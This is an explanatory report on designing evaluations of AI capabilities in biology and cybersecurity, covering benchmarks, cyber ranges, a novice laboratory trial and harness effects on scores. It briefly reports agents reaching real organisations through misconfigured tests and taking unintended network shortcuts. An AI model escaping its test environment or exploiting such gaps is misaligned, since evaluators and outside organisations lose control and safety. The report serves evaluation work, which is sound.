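Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and grade, but guessing earns 25% on WMDP. Li and colleagues point out that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, whereas a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a plan. Scores from different years may also come from different versions of the benchmark. The 2024 WMDP paper reports 1,520 biology questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses WMDP to test methods for removing knowledge from models, reports about 1,270.

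Troubleshooting questions are closer to the help a person in a laboratory would want. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. SecureBio, the organisation behind ABC-Bench, also made a 200-question molecular biology test on which the median expert scored 33%, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Once models beat experts by this much, such tests lose most of their value for ruling out an ability.

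LAB-Bench, released in 2024, covered a wider range of work, including reading figures, looking things up in databases and finding mistakes in protocols. Its multiple-choice format made grading easy, but models later got near-perfect scores in several categories. LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, and models usually have to write their own answers and find some of the material themselves. Laurent and colleagues asked about the same figures while giving the model the image, the whole paper or only the question, and scores fell at each step. Comparing these scores helps distinguish a model that can't read a figure from one that can't find it.

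LABBench2 also shows how templates can save money on some kinds of task. An in-house biologist wrote 20 templates for questions about DNA and protein sequences, and Laurent and colleagues turned each into 20 questions by changing the data. The resulting 400 tasks aren't 400 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that fails one variant will probably fail most others from the same template. By contrast, the benchmark has only 14 tasks on planning a complete DNA assembly.

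Experts who invent tasks may choose problems that are convenient to write. *K-Bench* (2026) describes how staff at the software company Benchling instead built questions from edits that scientists had made to published protocols. The mix of problems therefore reflects what goes wrong in practice. The questions will probably test few hazardous skills, though, because most scientists don't publish protocols for them.

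Agentic tasks have become more common since 2025. Agents in BixBench analyse biological data and can write their own code. ABC-Bench focuses more on making things. Its agents design DNA fragments, program a liquid-handling robot, and work on a dual-use design problem related to the security checks that DNA suppliers run. Every model Liu and colleagues tested beat the median specialist on all three tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task.

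Refusals make the other results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the fragment design task more than half the time, and its score was perfect only after the researchers corrected for those refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the dual-use task. To measure a model's ability on a task it always refuses, an evaluator needs access to a version that doesn't refuse, because the refusals only provide information about the safeguards.

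### Expert tasks packaged for a shared harness

Someone who pays experts for new tasks usually wants to run them alongside the rest of a composite. COMPOSITE-STEM, by Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026), is a useful example. It has 70 tasks, with 23 in chemistry, 20 in biology, 20 in physics and seven in mathematics. Most of the experts had already written questions for Humanity's Last Exam or similar benchmarks. They drafted tasks on a web platform, watched leading models attempt them, and used the results to fix unclear wording and mistakes in the grading.

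The team packaged each task in the format of Harbor, the framework that Shi and colleagues used for Harbor-Index. A package contains the instruction, the environment and the grading criteria, so other evaluators can run the tasks without consulting the experts. Half of the tasks have a single answer that a program can match. For nearly all the rest, five language models decide by majority vote whether the answer meets each criterion. Rubrics have from one to 40 criteria, with an average of 2.6.

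Claude Opus 4.6 did best in April 2026 with 21.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.6%, Grok 4.20 beta with 5.7% and GPT-5.4 with 4.3%. Each model attempted each of the 70 tasks once, so the standard error on the top score is about 5 points, and the order of the first two could easily be due to chance. Agents had only ten turns per task, and Gemini ran out in 26 of its 70 attempts, so part of the difficulty comes from the turn limit rather than the science.

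COMPOSITE-STEM would add expert difficulty to a composite but little relevance to weapons. Its biology tasks include interpreting medical scans and microscope images. Waters and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks didn't go through a full external audit, and all of them are public. An evaluator could copy the packaging and the method of revising tasks but test different skills.

### A laboratory trial of what written tests predict

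In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on written biology questions help people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus.

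The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059).

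Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. People with models did get further on average, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result on written and computer-based tasks. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two results measure different things in different people, so they aren't directly comparable. But the models were from about the same period, so their age can't explain much of the gap.

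Some of the gap probably comes from who asks the questions. Specialists write benchmark questions precisely and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences. Forty percent of participants who had models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Even on written tasks, models alone often did better than novices who were using them.

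A high score on a written proxy is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the work. It may be better evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same model, since a biologist can ask good questions and catch mistakes.

The trial doesn't settle the matter for newer models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without models to complete the sequence, and 40.4% of people with them. Models have improved since, and people are getting better at using them. The researchers also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. New tools may also remove the need for some manual skills. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly in all three experiments. A person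 set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model.

In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial also required roughly 22,600 hours of attendance, so nobody is likely to repeat it for every new model.

### Reuse, adapt or commission

An evaluator should reuse a benchmark if it tests the right skill, the best models still fail much of it, and its answers haven't leaked.

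Adapting existing tasks makes sense when their content is right but their format makes them too easy. Laurent and colleagues adapted some LAB-Bench questions about research papers by removing the answer options and rewording the questions. This takes less work than writing new tasks, but a specialist still has to check every answer, because an open question may have correct answers that the original options left out.

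Writing new tasks is worth the money when a model's results on some step would change the decision and no existing benchmark covers that step. Ten or twenty tasks that several specialists have attempted and debated are probably worth more than hundreds that nobody has checked. If the decision depends on what people could do with the model in a laboratory, more written tasks won't measure that, and the money should go towards a study with human participants.

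## Writing expert tasks in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a program can often decide whether an agent succeeded, so specialists don't have to debate the answer. This avoids one of the hardest problems in writing biology tasks. The usual method is to hide a secret string, called a flag, where an agent should be able to reach it only by breaking in. The agent succeeds if it submits the right string. Most of the difficulty is in setting up the environment. The author has to build computers that work and resemble real ones, keep the agent from getting out of them, and check that there is no easier way in than the intended one.

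### Building one task

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) presents 15 challenges that its makers wrote from scratch. In one, an administrator's password sits in plain text in a very long list of old commands. The agent has to find the password and use it to read the flag.

The first step is to choose the skill to test. 3CB is based on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The 2024 edition lists 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques in 14 categories. A catalogue makes gaps easy to see. For example, 3CB claims to cover every category, but the labels in its list of challenges cover only 13, with one or two challenges each. An evaluator worried about a particular threat should probably choose the steps where attackers without AI tend to get stuck.

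The next step is to build the machines. The password task needs little more than a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small computer and that the harness can reset before each attempt. Real software often needs more. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), which tested automatic reproduction of publicly reported vulnerabilities, 20 of the 71 successful cases needed several containers. Public reports usually name the affected version of a program, but *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that they don't explain how its services fit together or how to tell when they are ready. The task author has to work that out. The machines also need upkeep. *NICE* (2026) notes that images and set-up instructions tend to drift and break over time.

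The author then plants a weakness or reproduces a real one. Planting gives the author more control, but an invented weakness may be more obvious than a real one. To reproduce a real weakness, the author installs an old version of a program that is known to have it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly uses programs downloaded from fixed sources, so that everyone tests the same copies, and adds nothing that hints at the weakness.

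A reference solution shows that a task is possible. Many published competition challenges can't be built or solved, so *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) includes a solution script for each of its 40 tasks. These scripts run automatically to catch breakages, and separate probes check that the servers respond.

A task with a working solution may still have unintended shortcuts. In one Cybench task, the agent receives the server's source files, so Cybench puts a dummy flag in that copy and keeps the real one on the server. A task author can also run the reference solution against a copy of the machine with the vulnerability fixed, where it should fail. Another useful check is to have a colleague who hasn't seen the solution try to get the flag by any means. If the colleague finds it in a forgotten backup, the task doesn't test the intended skill.

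One reason to time human experts is that task authors judge difficulty poorly. 3CB's makers expected the password task to be very easy, but models completed it in only about 3% of runs, possibly because the surrounding commands distracted them. Human times are also imperfect predictors of agents' results, but they are more objective than an author's guess. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a suite of short cyber tasks that each test a narrow skill. It timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and few experts have attempted those under timed conditions. Timing three experts on the longest task, at 12 hours, would take about 36 hours of work.

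Finally, the author has to test isolation by checking everything the agent can reach, including the internet, the verifier and other agents. This is part of the work of writing a task because misconfigured tests let agents reach real organisations in 2026. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after several teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. Isolation can also make a test less realistic. AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it.

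### Where the tasks come from

An evaluator can avoid some of this work by adapting competition challenges, as Zhang, Perry and colleagues did, or by generating tasks from records of real vulnerabilities. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used such records to generate more than 1,500 tasks in which agents demonstrate a known vulnerability. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

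| Benchmark | Tasks | Construction | Human timing | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Researchers selected competition challenges and added solution scripts | Time of the first team to solve each task: 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | No unaided success on tasks above 11 minutes (2024); open-weight models: 17% to 27% (May 2026) |
| 3CB | 15, of which 4 are private | Researchers wrote every challenge | None reported | GPT-4o: 73% (2024) |
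| CyberGym | 1,507 | Programs and a language model processed vulnerability records; people checked a sample | General estimate of about 5 hours to reproduce a known fault | GPT-5: 22.0% (2025) |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Programs and agents built the tasks; experts reviewed the tests | None reported | GPT-5.4: 65.9% (2026) |

Competitions supply the puzzle, the flag and a human solve time. That time comes from the fastest team in a contest, so it probably understates what a typical professional would need. Zhang, Perry and colleagues also divided each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the fault. These questions let an agent earn partial credit, but they also guide it towards the answer.

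The more recent Cybench scores come from *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which gave each of four open-weight models ten attempts per task. None of the four was near the frontier, although the report treats their low scores as evidence of the limits of frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level competition-style tasks in April 2026. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. The research institute RAND suggests in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that competition challenges may be close to saturation.

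Writing challenges from scratch lets the author choose which skill to test and avoids answers that are already online. But it is slow, and the results go out of date. The June survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) still lists GPT-4o's 73% as the best result on 3CB. Someone would have to rerun the benchmark to learn much about current models from it.

CyberGym uses records from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that cause crashes. Once OSS-Fuzz detects that developers have fixed a fault, a program searches the previous day's code changes for the first version in which the recorded input no longer triggers the fault. This gives Wang, Shi and colleagues a faulty version, a repaired version and a known answer. GPT-4.1 then turns the developers' note about the repair into a description of the fault, and automated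 filters remove cases with vague notes. People checked 300 cases and found that the filtering had 96% precision. If that holds throughout, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks still have poor descriptions.

An agent receives the description and the faulty code, and must produce an input that causes a crash. The verifier runs this input on the faulty and repaired versions, and accepts it only if the faulty version alone crashes. This is a good way to check that the agent found the intended fault, but it can also reject valuable work. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed repaired versions, which led the researchers to 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

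Automation saves most of the work of finding faults, building programs and checking crashes, but experts still have to judge whether the tests are good enough. For CyberGym-E2E, the first filter removed about half the candidates, leaving roughly 1,400. About 1,200 remained after checks that the programs built and crashed as expected, and about 800 after an agent had tried to find and run the developers' own tests. Experts then checked whether those tests ran properly and covered the faulty code. They rejected 26%, leaving 615 tasks, and the team later used the same pipeline to expand the set to 920. Without this expert review of test coverage, which is the slowest part of the pipeline, some tasks could have rewarded repairs that broke the program.

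People also have to decide what counts as success. GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% on CyberGym-E2E when repairing any fault it found and demonstrated counted as success, but only 22.2% of its attempts also fixed the fault in the original record. Either figure is defensible, though the second is about a third of the first. Scores also depend on the spending limit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% with a limit of $10 per task and 62.6% without one.

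Other pipelines start with far more records. *SEC-bench* (2025) began with 38,201 and found adequate documentation for 4,836. By September 2026, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) had turned 343,214 records into 69,854 working environments for training models. *ReproBench* (2026) makes construction part of the test by giving the agent only a vulnerability's identifier and scoring how well the agent sets up the target.

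A large collection of tasks can still be narrow. CyberGym's tasks are more varied than those in many benchmarks, judging by how poorly three of them predict the full ranking in Shi and colleagues' Harbor study. But both CyberGym benchmarks cover memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because a standard tool can detect them automatically. Many web flaws and logic errors don't cause a crash, so they need other verifiers. The 15 challenges in 3CB cover more stages of an attack than the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym. For a composite, it seems best to take most of the short tasks from automated pipelines and use scarce expert time for a few long ones.

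### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network where people or agents can practise attacks. It has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without a password and has to take over the network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a later version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10.

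By then, AISI's short tasks barely separated the best models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. But AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, a long task, in only 3 of 10 attempts. Long tasks require an agent to keep track of what it has found, choose between possible next moves and recover from its mistakes.

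Small failure rates also compound over a long task. If the 32 steps were independent, an agent that succeeded at each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts (0.963^32). At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60%. This difference of about two percentage points per step would be hard to detect on short tasks, but here it doubles the completion rate. The calculation is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and an agent can retry a step or find a way around it.

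*CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, makes a similar case for long scenarios. It reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. That seems backwards, because a test that misses these failures would make a model look more capable than it is.

A long task can also leave an ability untested if the model gets stuck on another part. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment because it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

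Counting completed steps gives more information than counting finished attempts. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never finished, so its completion rate alone would have put it level with much weaker models. But steps aren't equally hard, and an agent that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones.

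Ten runs give a very imprecise estimate of the completion rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 26% to 88%. The difference between the two checkpoints could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint. With only ten runs, a single result changes the rate by 10 points. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported GPT-5.5's result as 2 in 10, while AISI's later post reported 3 in 10.

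One success still proves that a model can finish the task, so if an evaluator wants to rule an ability out, the first completed run matters much more than the exact success rate. Extra runs also improve the estimate only for this network. An evaluator would probably learn more about whether a model can attack networks in general from a second range than from another 30 runs on the first.

### Harder ranges and their limits

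AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, though a perfect record over 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

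AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it did not deliberately plant a route into the network. This is more realistic than planting a weakness, but it leaves the task author with no intended solution to script. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the range was too hard for them or impossible to solve.

The results also show how hard it is to close off unintended routes. A mistake in the router's settings let agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The mistake remained even though AISI had built the range with a specialist security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its design. It makes the successes somewhat less impressive, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, since that model failed despite having an easier start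 available.

The most important difference from a real attack is the lack of active defenders. The Last Ones has none, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but nobody to investigate an alert. An agent can therefore be noisy and try the same thing many times, which might get it caught on a well-monitored network. The NCSC warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

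Flags make tasks easier too. An agent that knows there is a flag has good reason to believe it can get it and to keep trying. A real attacker may not know whether a network has anything worth taking, or when to give up. CyberGym's main test goes further and tells the agent roughly what is wrong with the program.

The networks are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, cloud services or accumulated old software. AISI had to turn off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. In one 3CB challenge, the simulated person opens every link that arrives by email, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone.

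Some of these simplifications may make the test harder than reality. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' live networks, and old software often gives attackers more ways in. AISI says a bigger budget, a better harness or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Success on a range is therefore good evidence that an agent could attack a similar, weakly monitored network, but much weaker evidence that it could attack one with an alert security team.

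Evaluators can add realism in stages to see which change stops the agent. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes how PACEbench does this with 32 environments. The benchmark starts with single vulnerabilities, then adds harmless machines, attacks that spread from one machine to another, and, finally, working firewalls. Human defenders would be harder to add, because several people would have to work in shifts to cover a 15-hour run. An AI defender would be cheaper, but the attacker's score would then depend partly on the defender's skill, so evaluators would have to keep the same defender to compare models over time.

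## Running all the components under one harness

After choosing benchmarks and commissioning the missing tasks, an evaluator still has to run agents on all of them. Benchmarks from different makers are rarely compatible. One takes a patch as the answer, another an edited spreadsheet, and a third checks what the agent did in a set of simulated apps. Most also come with their own software for connecting a model to the tasks.

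Connecting m benchmarks to n harnesses takes up to m × n connections if each pair is connected separately, but only m + n if each benchmark and harness connects once to a common format. Shi and colleagues ran 54 benchmarks with four harnesses through their common format, Harbor, which took 54 + 4 = 58 connections instead of 54 × 4 = 216.

How much work a common format saves depends on the number of benchmarks and harnesses. Connecting three benchmarks to one harness takes three separate connections, but four with a common format. A small team should therefore probably borrow existing adapters, each of which is the code that translates one benchmark into the common format, instead of designing a format itself. Sharing adapters also spreads mistakes, because a fault in one affects every agent run through it.

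### Adapting one benchmark

Besides the instruction, environment and tests, a task in Harbor includes a reference solution, which contributors use to check the adapter.

Adapting SpreadsheetBench to a common harness, for example, required changes to its scoring code. The benchmark has 400 tasks based on questions from Excel forums, and the agent has to edit a workbook so that certain cells hold the right values. The original scoring code recalculated the workbooks with a component that exists only on Windows. The adapter's contributors replaced it with LibreOffice, a free office program that runs on other systems, and made 11 corrections to the scoring code. They then ran the reference solutions and all 400 passed, which shows that the tests accept correct answers but doesn't show whether they reject wrong ones.

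Each adapter then goes through three reviews. A program checks its format and documentation, one to three trained reviewers check that it is faithful to the original, and the team lead approves any difficult decisions. The reviews have produced more than 10,000 comments across all the adapters.

The remaining check is a parity experiment, in which the same agent attempts the original and adapted versions with the same model, tools, prompt and settings. Contributors normally run each version three times. For SpreadsheetBench, they ran all 400 tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. A test like this could show, for example, whether LibreOffice calculates some formulas differently from Excel.

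When the original benchmark had no agent, contributors add one to a copy of the benchmark and compare that copy with the Harbor version. Parity then shows that the two agent versions match, but their scores may still differ from the published ones. For example, on Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, agents that could write code scored substantially higher than models that answered directly.

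### How much disagreement should block release

An adapter passes if the difference between the two average scores is consistent with their standard errors. For k runs whose scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√k.

Suppose an agent scores 60%, 62% and 64% in three runs on the original benchmark and 57%, 59% and 61% in three runs on the adapted version. The averages are 62% and 59%, each with a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. The 3-point gap has a standard error of about 1.6, and with so few runs, the 95% interval for the true gap goes from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The data are compatible with no difference and also with a large one, so they don't justify putting the gap down to chance, as many people would.

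The rule is also easier to pass when the experiment is noisier. It would be better to decide in advance how much disagreement is tolerable, and to release the adapter only if the whole interval falls within that limit. The limit should depend on how the scores will be used. If evaluators plan to interpret 5-point differences between models, a limit of about 2.5 points seems sensible, and the example above would need more runs. If a score of 40% triggers a fuller assessment, a disagreement that could move a model across 40% should block release. A gap that is the same for every model matters much less if the scores are only used to rank models.

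The evidence for parity is weakest for some of the benchmarks that matter most. The full CyberGym benchmark needs about 10 terabytes of software images, so contributors checked only 10 of its 1,507 tasks. With three runs on each side and a 50% chance of success on each task, the two scores could differ by 25 points through chance alone. An evaluator who relies on CyberGym for a claim about cyberattacks should repeat the parity check with far more tasks.

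The choice of agent for a parity experiment also matters. GAIA2, the benchmark with simulated apps, passed its solution check on all 800 tasks. Reviewers later examined four of the tasks and found that the adapter never triggered the events the verifier was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. The parity experiment had used GAIA2's own agent, not the harnesses in the main evaluation, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem. At least part of a parity experiment should use the harness and the strongest model that the evaluator intends to test.

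### Settings that change a score

Even a faithful adapter leaves many settings open, and each can move a score by as much as a new model would.

**Tools and harness version.** Harbor's common harness, Terminus-2, lets a model type commands into a terminal but has no built-in tools for viewing images or searching the web, so some tasks are out of reach for reasons unrelated to the model. Scores can also change with the harness version. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex, OpenAI's harness. Accuracy was about 40% higher with the older version, and the newer one produced about a quarter as much text.

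**Internet access.** Agents with web access can look up leaked answers, especially if the instruction contains the task's identifier. Web access can also lower a score. Shi and colleagues saw Gemini start with the right answer on some knowledge questions and then replace it with conflicting information from the web. *UniACE* offers the option of using saved copies of web pages instead, so every model sees the same material.

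**Time and length limits.** Nadgir and colleagues recorded an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.6 calculated the correct answer but reached its 45-minute limit before the system collected it. Three of the study's four harnesses had that limit, and the fourth allowed five hours. Harbor-Index often sets the limit at 1.2 times the fastest leading model's running time, and 453 of its 1,476 attempts (31%) ran out of time without an answer. Stated limits may also differ from the ones applied. *UniACE* gives a maximum of 20 steps but reports an average of 34.6 for one model.

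An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 66% chance of at least one success in three, but its expected average score over the three attempts is still 30%. Evaluators therefore have to state which figure they use, and when they repeat an attempt. Shi and colleagues repeat attempts that fail because of an outage or a broken environment, but not those that end in a timeout or a refusal. Counting refusals as failures is suitable for a leaderboard, but not for a test of dangerous abilities.

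Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Shi and colleagues used each company's default, which was medium for GPT-5.4 and high for Claude Opus 4.6. They warn that public leaderboards often show GPT-5.4 at its highest setting. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

**Judge model.** If a judge accepts 5% of incorrect answers, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 24%. The adapter for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses GPT-5 mini as the judge by default. But its parity experiment used GPT-4o mini to match the original, so it didn't test the default judge. In *UniACE*, Gemini 3 Flash is both the judge and one of the models tested, which is best avoided.

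The model can also change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model but keep its name, and that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Six of the nine models in the Harbor-Index results ran through OpenRouter. Reports should give the provider and the dates of the runs.

### What existing systems hold constant

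Several teams have built systems for running many agent benchmarks, and they differ mainly in what they keep the same.

| System | Held constant | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Method of running tasks, recording attempts and counting costs | Harness, usually specific to each benchmark |
| AstaBench | Controls for cost and access to tools, within scientific research | Agents |
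| AgentCompass | Tasks, scoring and the format of records | Harness, chosen by the evaluator |
| UniACE | One harness, one randomness setting and one judge model | Models |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard accepts any agent that follows a short programming interface. Kapoor and colleagues mostly used harnesses that other researchers had written for each benchmark, such as SWE-Agent for SWE-bench. They also tried one general harness on three benchmarks. Using a separate harness for each benchmark is good for comparing models within a benchmark, but a model may do better at coding than at customer service simply because the coding harness is better. Borrowed harnesses can also have faults. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results from one customer-service harness after finding that it leaked benchmark data.

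*AgentCompass* makes it easy to change only the harness, which can change scores substantially. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.0% with a small harness called Mini-SWE-agent and 63.0% with OpenHands, a larger one. The same switch lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72.4% to 61.8%, so its 28.4-point lead over Gemini became a 1.2-point deficit. Scores also differed from those developers had published. GLM-5.2 scored 15 points above its official result on SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on a web research benchmark.

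*UniACE* standardises the most, running every model through one harness not designed for any particular benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.6 points higher in this harness on a set of database tasks, apparently because the original software often couldn't read the model's commands. On simulated shop customer service, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.2% to 20.0% in the original harness but lost 28.7% to 55.7% in the common one. *UniACE* suggests that GPT-4o's longer messages delayed its actions or caused formatting errors.

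### A common harness or each company's own

The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo is a problem for the usual argument for a common harness, which is that any difference between two models' scores must then come from the models. That is true, but the difference may lie in how well each model suits the harness, which is not the ability most readers care about.

Evaluators might use each company's own harness because customers, and people who misuse models, will often use it too, and because the developer may have trained the model to work with it. But a higher score could then come from a better model or from better software around it, and the evaluator can't tell which. Companies also update these harnesses often, which makes it hard to measure progress over time.

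Shi and colleagues estimated how much the model and the harness each contribute to benchmark results. They ran eight models, each in Terminus-2 and in its own company's harness, and fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451, which was 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by those of the harnesses.

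This is good evidence that a better harness won't turn a weak model into a leading one, but it doesn't show that harnesses are unimportant. The models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so their scores could be expected to vary widely, whereas all four harnesses were serious products. A difference of 0.087 is nearly 9 percentage points, more than the gap between many leading models. An average effect can also hide a harness that helps one model and hurts another.

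Harbor-Index 1.0 gives a more recent comparison, with every model run in Terminus-2 and one other harness. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the other harness was their own company's, and for the remaining six models it was Claude Code. The costs are approximate and cover all 82 tasks.

| Model | Other harness | Score there | Terminus-2 score | Cost there | Terminus-2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
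| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 28.0% | 19.5% | $178 | $155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.7% | 15.9% | $269 | $293 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 13.4% | 11.0% | $74 | $89 |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 8.5% | 9.8% | $205 | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 6.1% | 8.5% | $191 | $33 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3.7% | 6.1% | $66 | $18 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 4.9% | 4.9% | $201 | $36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 4.9% | 3.7% | $177 | $35 |
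| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 2.4% | 2.4% | $49 | $4 |

All three models run in their own companies' harnesses did better there than in Terminus-2. None of the other six gained more than about a point from Claude Code, and three did slightly worse. This fits the idea that developers tune models and harnesses to each other, but these six are also weaker models and may have less to gain from extra tools. Each model attempted each task once per harness, so small differences mean very little. The gap is seven tasks for GPT-5.5 and one for GLM 5.2. The table doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may be able to score higher than 28.0%.

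A company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, and no harness was best for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73.1 points out of 100 with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and 69.8 with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That difference is small and comes from one attempt per task. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B varied much more, from 65.1 with its best harness to 25.9 with its worst.

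Stronger models' average scores generally varied less across harnesses, but the share of tasks they fully completed still depended on the harness, varying by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Completion may matter more than partial credit for many high-stakes abilities, since a cyberattack that is only mostly complete may be of little use to an attacker.

For a composite, it seems reasonable to run the general components in a common harness and the high-stakes ones in both a common harness and the company's own. The common harness lets the evaluator compare models, and the company's harness gives a better idea of what the system can do.

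### What failure in one harness shows

CORE-Bench is the clearest example of why a low score in one harness doesn't show that a model can't do the tasks. It asks an agent to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark and ran a 39-task version in four harnesses. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with Codex but only 51.3% with CORE-Agent, which the benchmark's makers had written for these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code, so CORE-Agent wasn't simply a bad harness.

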